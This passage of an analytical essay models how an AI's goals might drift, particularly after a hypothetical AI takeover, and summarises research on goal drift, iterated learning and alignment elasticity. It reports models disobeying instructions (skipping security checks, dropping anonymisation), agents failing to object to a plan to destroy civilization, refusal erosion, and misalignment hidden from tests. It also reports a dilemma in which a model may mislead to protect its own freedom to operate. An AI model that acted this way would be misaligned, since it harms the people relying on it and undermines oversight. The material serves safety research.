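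A consistent push of size b per step moves the AI a distance of nb after n steps, while random steps of length s move it about s√n. The push moves it further once n exceeds (s/b)², so a push 1 per cent as long as a random step overtakes the random motion after 10,000 steps. A weak force toward or away from human values could therefore matter more than the randomness, particularly if it pulled the AI toward one place in goal space.

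### Whether counting goals tells us anything

The model treats equal volumes of goal space as equally likely places to end up. AI safety researchers' counting argument relies on the same idea. According to this argument, far more goals would be bad for humans than good for them, so we should expect a bad one unless we have a particular reason to expect a good one. Researchers usually apply it to the goals an AI first gets from training, but it works the same way for drift.

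Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, which concerns AIs that pretend to be aligned during training so that they can pursue other goals later. They point out that an argument of the same form leads to a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. The number of possible rules that get those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules give nonsense on the other problems. The network still learned to add, which it would never have done if training were equally likely to find any of these rules.

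Neural networks can represent the bad rules, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed in an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe. The experimenters rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Most had parameters close to those of networks that worked well, yet ordinary training avoids the bad ones.

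Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them only into an event happening or not happening, every event has a 50 per cent chance.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. Choosing the two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc gives 1/4.

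The survivable region has the same problem. Suppose an AI leaves humans a share w of everything it controls, and people need at least a billionth to survive. If every value of w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, they are almost certain to get enough. If instead every order of magnitude from 10⁻⁹⁰ up to 1 is equally likely, only nine of the ninety are large enough, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If most goals don't involve humans, w is usually zero and the chance is smaller still.

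Whether drift is "unbiased" depends on how we measure it. If each step is equally likely to double or halve the share w, its order of magnitude has no tendency to rise or fall. But the average of 2w and w/2 is 1.25w, so the expected share grows by a quarter with each step.

Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope thought that the counting argument works if we count settings of a network's parameters instead of the rules they produce. Many settings produce the same simple rule, so simple rules get more weight. Counted this way, the argument correctly predicts that networks learn to add. One commenter argued that it still predicts bad goals, because a design that leaves the goal to chance is simpler to specify than one whose goal is to be helpful. On this view, every reasonable way of weighting goals gives human-compatible ones a tiny share of the total.

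Another commenter answered that this seemed to rule out much of what machine learning already does. For example, AI assistants follow instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include. In one experiment, an AI was trained on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger rules would have fitted those games equally well.

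Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else. If Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. But learning that Bob loves Mexican food should quickly change that guess, and Carlsmith accepted that good evidence about what training favours could outweigh the count in the same way. Belrose replied that the counting argument fails once we reject the principle of indifference, and that it is fair to call negligible evidence "no evidence".

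The comments below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* include a similar discussion. One reader imagined every possible setting of the parameters of an enormous neural network, and thought that only a vanishingly small fraction of the settings that give a superintelligence would give a friendly one. The author replied that the same reasoning applies to animals. Hardly any of the possible genomes for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. We don't know how hard it would be to find a process that is as reliable at producing AIs that leave people alive as evolution is at producing legs.

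The reader also offered some odds, which he called the first numbers that came into his head. He put the chance of friendliness at one in a number with thousands of digits for a random superintelligence, about 20 per cent for one built on a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. These are not reliable estimates, but they show that someone can accept the counting argument and still think that the outcome depends almost entirely on the process that produces the AI.

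Belrose and Pope are right that a count proves little when we don't know the process. But their evidence supports optimism about training more than optimism about drift. Networks learn to add because their training examples are sums with the right answers. After a takeover, the AI in charge chooses how to train its successors, and the crystal-grower would choose examples of good crystal-growing. If its successors learn what it intends to teach them, as the network learned addition, they will also care about crystals. Reliable training would make each step of the drift smaller without turning the drift toward human goals.

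### The same walk for an AI with good goals

Nothing in the model depends on the AI being misaligned. If a perfectly aligned AI starts at the centre of the ball, its expected squared distance from the centre also grows by s² with each step. *Homework Assignment 2 Probability Theory III* (2014), a university problem sheet, includes an exercise to derive the average time that Brownian motion takes to leave a ball. For a random walk that starts at the centre, this is about r²/s² steps, or 10,000 if each step is 1 per cent of r. In a hundred dimensions, an AI that has drifted to 2r is about as unlikely to return to the ball as the crystal-grower is to reach it. Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned AI to a warm pot in a cold room, whose heat scatters because there are many more ways for it to be spread out than concentrated.

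Matthew Barnett considers something like this fairly likely. In his scenario, people hand over almost all work and power to AIs whose values are very close to ours. Pressures from their environment and their own culture then change the AIs' values until the AIs stop listening to humans. A critic asked how this could happen while the AIs still wanted their successors to be aligned. He granted that random changes could move an AI away from human values if its own values only resembled them, since each change could be too small to notice.

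But an AI might instead aim to do whatever people would want after careful thought. If it got slightly worse at predicting this, it could still work out that people would want it to correct the error. If it picked up a small new motive, its other goals would give it reason to remove that motive before it grew. Barnett answered that humans fail to stop their own values from drifting. Stopping the drift might require restricting what adults say to one another in private, and each change looks harmless at the time. His critic thought most of these obstacles would be weaker for AIs, which people can design and monitor, although strong competition might leave AIs with few resources for monitoring.

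The random walk assumes that nothing corrects small changes to an AI's goals. If an aligned AI could detect and undo such changes, a misaligned one might too, and the crystal-grower would keep wanting crystals. Correcting them may be harder for the crystal-grower, though. An AI that aims to do what people want can check its understanding against living people, or against what they wrote. The crystal-grower has nothing outside itself to consult, so if it can't read its own goal, it may not notice when that goal changes.

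## Whether observed drift in AI systems has a direction

An unbiased random walk has nothing to bring it back, but many real systems do. The frequency of mains electricity wanders all day, yet it stays near its nominal value because the grid's regulators keep correcting it. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) models this wandering with an equation that also works for an AI's goals:

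dX = −θ(X − μ)dt + σdW

X is the AI's current goal, a point in goal space, and dX is the change in that goal over a very short time dt. The pull is toward the point μ, and θ sets its strength. Because θ multiplies the gap X − μ, the pull grows with distance from μ. The last term is the random motion from the previous section. In that term, dW is a tiny step with no preferred direction, and σ sets its size. If θ is zero, only the random motion remains. Mathematicians call the version with a pull an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

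The AI's starting goal matters less and less as the pull acts on it. After time t, the average gap between the goal and μ is e^(−θt) times its original size. With θ = 0.01, the gap halves after 69 units of time, and less than 1 per cent of it remains after 500. If the same pull acted on a crystal-growing AI and a perfectly aligned one, both would end up with goals near μ.

The goal never settles at μ, because the random steps keep moving it. In each unit of time, these steps add σ² to the variance of each coordinate (its average squared distance from μ), while the pull removes 2θ times the current variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/2θ. Over d coordinates, the average squared distance is then dσ²/2θ, so the typical long-run distance from μ is σ√(d/2θ).

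Suppose d = 100 and σ = 0.1. With a weak pull of θ = 0.01, the typical distance is 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7.1. With θ = 1, it is 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7. With no pull, the goal would be about 100 units from its starting point after 10,000 units of time, and would still be moving away.

Suppose the human-compatible goals fill a ball of radius 1. If μ is at the centre of the ball, the strong pull keeps the AI's goal inside almost all the time, while the weak pull leaves it about 7 units from the centre. If μ is 3 units from the centre, the strong pull keeps the goal about 3 units from the centre too, outside the ball. A strong pull therefore helps humans only if μ lies in or very near the human-compatible region.

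A strong pull toward the wrong place can even be worse than a weak one. Take the AI that spares people whenever its concern for them exceeds a threshold, which an unbiased walk is certain to cross eventually. If μ is one unit short of the threshold, the AI's concern is high enough about 8 per cent of the time when θ = 0.01, and practically never when θ = 1. (People would also have to live through the other 92 per cent.)

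We therefore need to know where drift is centred as well as whether it has limits. An AI that corrects every accidental change to its goal is pulled strongly back to its original goal, which for the crystal-grower is making crystals.

### Conversations that level off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether drift in conversations levels off. They asked language models to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always using exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Later turns included requests that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next piece of text with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that served as their standard for following the original instructions. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when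 the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model, whereas accumulating errors should have made it rise turn after turn. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted the line ΔD = a + bD, where D is the divergence at one turn and ΔD is the change by the next. A negative b means that the divergence tends to fall after a high value, and the average change is zero at D = −a/b. For the smaller of two LLaMA models, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Reminding this model of the rules at two of the turns lowered the level to 17.6, but reminders slightly raised the larger model's level, from 14.8 to 15.7. In a second experiment, models played the customers of a shop or an airline, and reminders reduced their average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent.

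These results count against runaway drift, but they are weaker evidence for a pull than they seem. A gentle pull would give a value of b slightly below zero. Most of the fitted values are close to −1 or beyond it, and a value of −1 means that the divergence at the next turn doesn't depend on the present one. Each turn therefore looks like a fresh draw around a fixed level, not like a displaced goal gradually moving back. Eight turns also give only seven changes, and even an unbiased random walk tends to produce a negative b in a record that short.

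The levels are distances, so they don't show which way a model moved. Two models could both be 15 units from GPT-4.1 after moving in opposite directions. Dongre and colleagues also studied only the loss of information during a conversation, which they distinguish from a departure from intended values. For example, a model can stop following an instruction to write three bullet points without any change in its values.

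### Agents that follow their own record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied agents pursuing an assigned goal in a simulated investment fund, a setup from an earlier study by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The agent has instructions to maximise profit, while messages from worried stakeholders urge it to care about the environment. Its drift score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal, and 1 when all of it is in stocks that serve the rival goal.

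The researchers ran the simulation for 30 steps with ten random set-ups. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, but newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

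In another test, the researchers changed the agent's instructions after 15 steps, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

These agents behave as if their goals are pulled toward a centre that moves. An agent that imitates its own past is hard to push off course, but once something does, the new behaviour becomes part of the past it imitates. The centre therefore moves with the goal, so the pull can't return the goal to where it started. If a ruling AI's successors learned what to want from their predecessors' records, each error could persist and the next one could add to it, much as in an unbiased random walk.

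The effect was smaller in a simulated emergency room, where agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients pushed them to see the sickest people first. When newer models continued a run that GPT-4o-mini had started under this pressure, all but Qwen3-235B recovered well. Menon and colleagues think this may be mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. Recovery here meant going back to treating insured patients first, which most people would consider the worse goal, so resisting drift can mean keeping a bad goal.

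### Drift toward what training taught

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested direction more explicitly in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They gave coding agents twelve programming tasks in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another and code comments that argued for the other value. They then swapped the two values and repeated the experiment, with ten runs of each version. If drift happened only because the agents gave in to pressure, it should have been about equally strong in both directions.

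GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 all drifted more readily in one direction than in the other. When GPT-5 mini had instructions to save time by skipping a security check and saw comments in favor of the check, it disobeyed increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. When it had instructions to run the check and saw comments in favor of saving time, it hardly drifted. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved readily toward protecting people's privacy and almost never away from it. Grok Code Fast 1, however, had instructions to make user records anonymous and stopped doing so in response to comments about the usefulness of the full data. Saebo and colleagues suspect that its safety training was weaker.

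This is the clearest evidence that drift in present systems can have a direction, and the direction seems to depend on each model's training. It is also odd to call the result a change of values, because GPT-5 mini's learned values stayed the same while the assigned goal lost influence over its behavior. The model acted like a careful engineer who is told to cut corners and gradually goes back to being careful. A misaligned AI that worked the same way would gradually stop following any instruction to be kind to people and return to the goals it learned in training.

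### A shared direction in simulated societies

If different models moved toward the same values, they might share an attractor, a region they tend to move toward from many starting points. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, report what looks like one. They created 1,238 characters from real people's answers to the World Values Survey and had language models play them in 3,895 conversations about subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. Each character took part in about six conversations on average and kept a summary of the earlier ones, including any change in its views.

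Another model rated each character's values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival", which stresses economic and physical security, to "self-expression". On a strict test, values drifted in 1.9 per cent of characters with GPT-4o, 3.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4 per cent with the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. The test probably understates the change because it compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two.

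The largest shift was in the same direction with all three models. Many characters assigned traditional values and a position midway between survival and self-expression ended up traditional and survival-minded. They made up 12.8 per cent of all characters with GPT-4o, 20.5 per cent with Gemini and 21.2 per cent with Gemma. But these figures compare the values the researchers assigned with the values the judge identified at the end. On the strict test, fewer than half of the characters expressed their assigned values even in their first two conversations. Since at most 6.4 per cent drifted after that, most of the shared shift must have been there almost from the start.

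The models may therefore share a default strong enough to override an assigned character almost at once. Or the topics may be responsible, since people who discuss unemployment benefits and crop prices naturally talk about economic security. Several combinations of values that were rare in the survey also became more common, so the default isn't a single combination. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, so Atif and colleagues treat all their percentages as approximate.

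*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a more alarming case from a community of AI agents. In a thread called "Destruction of Human Civilization", one agent set out steps for achieving it. Not every agent supported the idea at first, but later participants neither objected nor reported it. The paper attributes this to the tendency of models in a closed group to go along with the conversation, which can gradually outweigh their safety training. One thread can't establish how common this is, but it is another example of agents taking their direction from what is already in their context.

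### Drift that keeps going

Drift seems to go further when it changes an agent's parameters or its long-term memory. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, trained models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. They tested the models with harmful requests every ten steps, and the share of safe responses trended clearly downward over 200 steps.

The same study also tested an agent whose parameters stayed the same. The agent did three rounds of ordinary software work and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4 per cent when it could read them.

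This drift has a direction in that it leads away from refusal, but it may not lead toward anything in particular. Refusing harmful requests is a narrow habit, so random changes with no preferred direction would also tend to weaken it. The model may have been pulled toward obeying every request, or it may have lost the habit because nothing in the new work maintained it.

Other failures are sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovers. Neither the unbiased walk nor the steady pull describes this well. If an AI's goals changed in the same way, a long period of stability would offer little reassurance, because a single jump could determine where they ended up.

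Different training can also change the values a model is pulled toward. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values of language models through post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The first stage, which uses examples of good responses, largely set the models' values. A second stage, which teaches a model to prefer some responses over others, changed them very little with the usual data, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values. With a much larger contrast between those responses, the second stage could override the first. A ruling AI that trained its own successors could choose equally strong training signals, so the values that models seem reliably pulled toward today might change after a takeover.

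### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues' Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They compare the AI to a warm pot in a cold room, which a burner can keep warm only until the gas runs out. Tests for misalignment may similarly stop working, because a model trained against the same test for long enough can learn to pass it without being aligned.

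Clymer and colleagues then object that their own argument is "suspiciously general". Developers would notice open misalignment and correct it, so a drifting AI would have to become misaligned and also hide it well. That state is very specific too, so random changes could move AIs out of it just as easily. The argument supports drift in one direction only if three further claims are true. Far more settings of a model's parameters must produce hidden misalignment than alignment. Paths must connect the two kinds of setting without the model doing badly in training along the way. Long training must also tend to end in the larger group of settings, those that produce hidden misalignment. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

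Random changes should also erode a misaligned AI's goals after a takeover, because a goal such as growing crystals is as specific as being aligned. But there is no reason to expect those changes to lead to another specific goal, so an AI that lost its interest in crystals this way shouldn't be expected to become interested in people.

Their simulation of 10,000 agents, in which alignment fell with the logarithm of the number of steps, shows that the goal selection preserves depends on who does the selecting. When the detector catches an agent, an aligned agent replaces it and inherits its rate of drift from the current population. After ten steps, most of the remaining agents are ones that take more than ten steps to drift, and after twenty steps, more than twenty. An agent's chance of drifting at step t is therefore roughly proportional to 1/t. Adding up these chances gives a logarithm,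 so the population loses about as much alignment between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 10 and 20. If an AI that wanted to grow crystals did the policing, its successors' commitment to growing crystals would also fall with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They trained LLaMA-3-70B on ordinary instruction-following examples, which neither rewarded nor punished misalignment, and then gave it dilemmas in the form of emails. In one, a company that opposes a law requiring off-switches for AI asks the model for technical arguments, and the model can give an honest assessment or a misleading one that protects its own freedom to operate. LLaMA-3-70B showed little drift. When they trained GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They could not explain the difference between the two models and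 called the results inconclusive.

They think the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. One of their reasons is that the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, appears mostly benign even though its makers did not train it to be honest or harmless. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* expresses more concern about the near future. It argues that an AI that starts with largely benign motives could develop dangerous ones while people are using it, and that companies that test only before release would miss the change.

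### How long an experiment would have to run

Nearly all of these experiments measure what models write or do in conversations and short tasks, usually with a newly assigned goal. A powerful AI's manners, habits and obedience might all change while its final goal, which it pursues as an end in itself, stayed the same. An AI could also keep behaving the same way while its reasons changed.

A weak pull would also be very hard to detect over such short periods. With θ = 0.01 per step, a goal under a pull has spread only about 5 per cent less than an unbiased one after ten steps. After 100 steps it has spread about a third less, and over a thousand generations the pull would largely determine where the goal ended up. Most of the studies here lasted between eight and 45 steps, so they could easily miss a pull that had a large effect in the long run.

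Instead of watching for longer, researchers could look for what might push drift in a particular direction and measure each possible source separately. One reader of the post by Clymer and colleagues suggested where to begin. He expects that if something damages the later training that makes a language model a good assistant, the model will revert toward the behaviour it learned first, when it was predicting human-written text.

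## How strongly training on human text pulls a model back

If that reader is right, language models tend to drift back toward the pretraining prior, the tendencies a model acquires from its first training on mostly human-written text. Post-training uses far less data. If its effects wear off while the prior remains, a misaligned AI's successors might keep returning to tendencies they learned from people.

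The clearest reason to expect this comes from research on how languages change. Children learn a language from people who once learned it the same way. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this iterated learning and describes simulations in which the first learners received random pairings of signals and meanings. As each learner passed the language to the next, it became regular, with parts of each signal standing for parts of its meaning. This happened because learners can work out a regular pairing from other examples, while an arbitrary one survives only if every learner happens to see it. The languages therefore came to suit the learners, and the same might happen to AIs' goals if AIs passed them on by example.

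### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved where such a chain ends up when the learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing data, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the hypothesis would produce that data, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior.

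Suppose each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior, then produces the data for the next learner. Far down the chain, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis is that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

Suppose each AI in a chain adopts a goal after seeing one action by its predecessor. The goal is either human-like or alien, and every AI has a prior of 0.9 for human-like and 0.1 for alien. Actions match the predecessor's goal 80 per cent of the time. An AI that sees an alien action weighs 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the human-like goal against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the alien one, so it adopts the human-like goal with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent. If it sees a human-like action, that probability is 0.72/0.74, or about 97 per cent.

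An alien AI produces an alien action 80 per cent of the time, so its successor is human-like with probability 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.97, or about 0.75. A human-like AI has an alien successor with probability about 0.08. In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance, so the human-like share is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.08), or exactly 0.9 with unrounded figures. A chain that starts with an alien AI is human-like with probability 0.75 after one generation and 0.87 after two.

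If 900 of 1,000 such chains are human-like, all 1,000 together produce 740 human-like actions and 260 alien ones. The AIs that see the human-like actions split into 720 human-like and 20 alien, and those that see the alien actions split into 180 human-like and 80 alien. The number of human-like AIs is therefore 900 again (720 + 180).

How accurately each AI's actions reveal its goal affects the speed of the return:

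| Actions that match the goal | Chance that an alien AI's successor is human-like | Generations to halve the gap from the long-run share | Long-run human-like share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | less than 1 | 90% |
| 99% | 9% | 6 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | about 620 | 90% |

If the match is perfect, the chain never leaves whichever of the two goals it starts with, so the first AI's goal lasts forever. If a ruling AI could show its successors almost exactly what it wanted, the prior would therefore pull their goals back only weakly.

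Griffiths and Kalish found that chains behave differently when each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis. In the example, if actions match the goal 80 per cent of the time, the human-like goal remains more probable even after a learner sees an alien action, so every successor is human-like. But if they match more than 90 per cent of the time, each learner adopts whichever goal fits the action it saw. The prior then has no effect, and in the long run the two goals are equally common.

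Real goals have more than two possible values, but this may matter less than it did for the random walk. A study listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography proves that, for Bayesian learners with n yes-or-no settings, the number of generations to convergence grows no faster than n log n. Doubling the settings from 100 to 200 raises that bound by a factor of about 2.3. So if even a modest pull led to the human-compatible region, the AI's goals would get there far sooner than by an unbiased walk.

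The theorem assumes that learners see only what their predecessors produce. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues that relaxed this assumption. People in chains of eight played unfamiliar video games, and each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved about as well as individuals with unlimited lives, presumably because each player could check the message against the game. A crystal-grower's successors could also learn both from their predecessor and from the crystals they grew. If their makers rewarded them for good crystals, that evidence would counteract any prior that favoured something else.

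### Chains of language models

Researchers have tried several versions of this experiment on language models. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4, an older model, the age of a random man and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for this and several other tasks, such as judging how often a coin lands heads. The chains settled within 12 steps, and the results looked much like those from similar chains of people. For the coin, both people and GPT-4 ended with estimates near zero or one.

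This is good evidence that a model trained on human text can share some human expectations. But GPT-4's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so nothing could have displaced its prior. Expectations about coins and lifespans are also very different from goals.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass a text along a chain of 50 steps. At each step the model rephrased the text, continued it or took inspiration from it. The researchers used 20 starting texts and measured properties such as length and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one. A slope of one means that differences between the starting texts persist in full, while a slope of zero means that the line predicts the same final value for every chain, which makes that value a strong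 attractor. For example, if the line were 0.02 + 0.1 × initial toxicity, texts that start at 0.9 and 0.1 would end at 0.11 and 0.03.

Attractors were stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) could change both an attractor's position and its strength. The attractor therefore reflects all of a model's training so far, including the post-training that might have made it misaligned.

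In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into another language and back. Some of the resulting chains ended up repeating a small set of sentences, while others kept producing new ones until the experiment ended. The outcome depended partly on the first sentence and partly on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

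In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained the model at every step, which makes their experiment a closer parallel to AIs that train successors. They had a language model write 50,000 passages, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them, had the new model write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Some chains of models began with ordinary human text and others with artificial text that had perfectly regular grammar. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar forms. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the chains that began with human text, and from 0.52 to 0.33 in those that began with artificial text.

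The two kinds of chain ended in nearly the same place, as the theorem would predict, but their output was unlike human writing, which scores about 0.43. The models increasingly regularised irregular verbs, writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept only 32 per cent of their original variety, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. A model's prior includes its own bias towards simple and frequent patterns, so a chain can return to the prior and still lose much of what people wrote. If values behaved like grammar, those that appear rarely in the text or depend on context would disappear first.

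Guo and colleagues also stopped this decline by keeping only the 70 per cent of passages that another model scored highest on tests of whether a reader could recover their content. The score after ten generations was then 0.48, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70 per cent. Whoever selects the training data can therefore keep a chain from settling where it otherwise would. The researchers caution that nobody knows when fine-tuning a neural network behaves like Bayesian sampling, so they use the theorem as a guide to how these chains behave, without claiming that it applies exactly.

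### Elasticity

A second line of research concerns whether a single model returns to its pretraining when something disturbs it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and explains it by treating a language model as a way to compress text. The better a model predicts a passage, the more it can compress that passage. A model that gives a passage probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a passage with a probability of one in 1,024 takes about ten bits.

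Because a model has limited capacity, it compresses several datasets best overall by fitting the largest one most closely. Ji and colleagues derive that when a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, because the same force stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one.

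This argument assumes the model compresses all its training data together. In practice, a model trains on one dataset after another, and the most recent one can have far more influence than its size would suggest. The theory therefore needs experimental support.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model and saved copies of it along the way. They then trained earlier and later copies on each other's answers. Training loss (a measure of prediction error) was lower when the later copy trained on the earlier copy's answers in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The researchers take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

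Their second experiment tested for a rebound. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour by then. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

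It is hard to tell from this how much of the change was a return, because the new examples pushed the models in the same direction as the supposed pull. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test because it used ordinary, harmless instructions. The researchers calculated how strongly each example would change a model's parameters, then fine-tuned some copies of the model on the 3,000 examples with the strongest effect and others on 3,000 with a middling effect.

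The strongest examples contained nothing unsafe, but training on them moved Qwen-2.5-7B further back toward its pretrained version than training on the middling examples did. The strongest examples left the model at a KL divergence of 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its aligned one, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for the middling examples. They also raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 2 to 18 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the middling examples. Many of the strongest examples asked for a very short answer where the aligned model would have written a long one.

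The second model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, moved in the same direction but not nearly as far. Even after training on the strongest examples, it diverged by 0.14 from the aligned version and 0.51 from the pretrained one. So the pull is probably real, but a few thousand examples may undo only a small part of post-training.

Researchers usually see elasticity as a problem because it can undo safety training. After a takeover, it might help. If the crystal-grower acquired its goal from a small amount of late training, careless retraining might weaken that goal and leave the AI closer to what it learned in pretraining. But if the goal came from a huge amount of training on crystal-growing, that training might pull the AI back more strongly than pretraining does.

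### How easily later training sets values

Fairly small datasets can change the values a model expresses within hours of training, though a strong pull from pretraining should make those values hard to change. *Value Drifts*, a study of post-training, found that most of the change came early. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the share of neutral answers to questions about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the model instead became more supportive of immigration. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views.

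Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the values in the data more precisely. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and mixed the two parties' answers in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. On subjects covered in training, models that answered directly became more one-sided than the data. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture could make even the most partisan of these models neutral again. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, preserved much more of the earlier preference. With this method, the researchers needed data with a clear majority of the other party's answers to make a strongly partisan model neutral.

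The earlier preference could also persist after it no longer showed in a model's answers. Liu and colleagues trained some models to agree with Republicans, and then, over two more stages, to agree with Democrats. When these models were trained on Republican answers again, they switched sides on 83 per cent of the questions they had answered the Democratic way, compared with 28 per cent for models that had agreed with Democrats from the start. With one fewer stage of training, the gap was much smaller, at 37 per cent against 26. This looks like elasticity, but the models were returning to the first stage of their post-training, not to their original training on human text. Later stages of training may therefore pull a model back too.

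### When reward replaces imitation

In pretraining and most fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, it tries things and is rewarded when they work, so its reward may not depend on whether its methods are humanlike. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that if a model is rewarded only for correct final answers, the language of the reasoning it writes before answering can move any distance from human language while its reward keeps rising. Fine-tuning on fixed examples limits how far that language can move.

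The proof shows what is possible, but Sullivan and Koller accept that reinforcement learning is often biased toward solutions close to the original model. They expected drift mainly on tasks the model could not already do. To test this, they trained copies of three small models on school mathematics problems, some by reward and some by example. They measured how well other models could guess a copy's final answer from part of its written reasoning.

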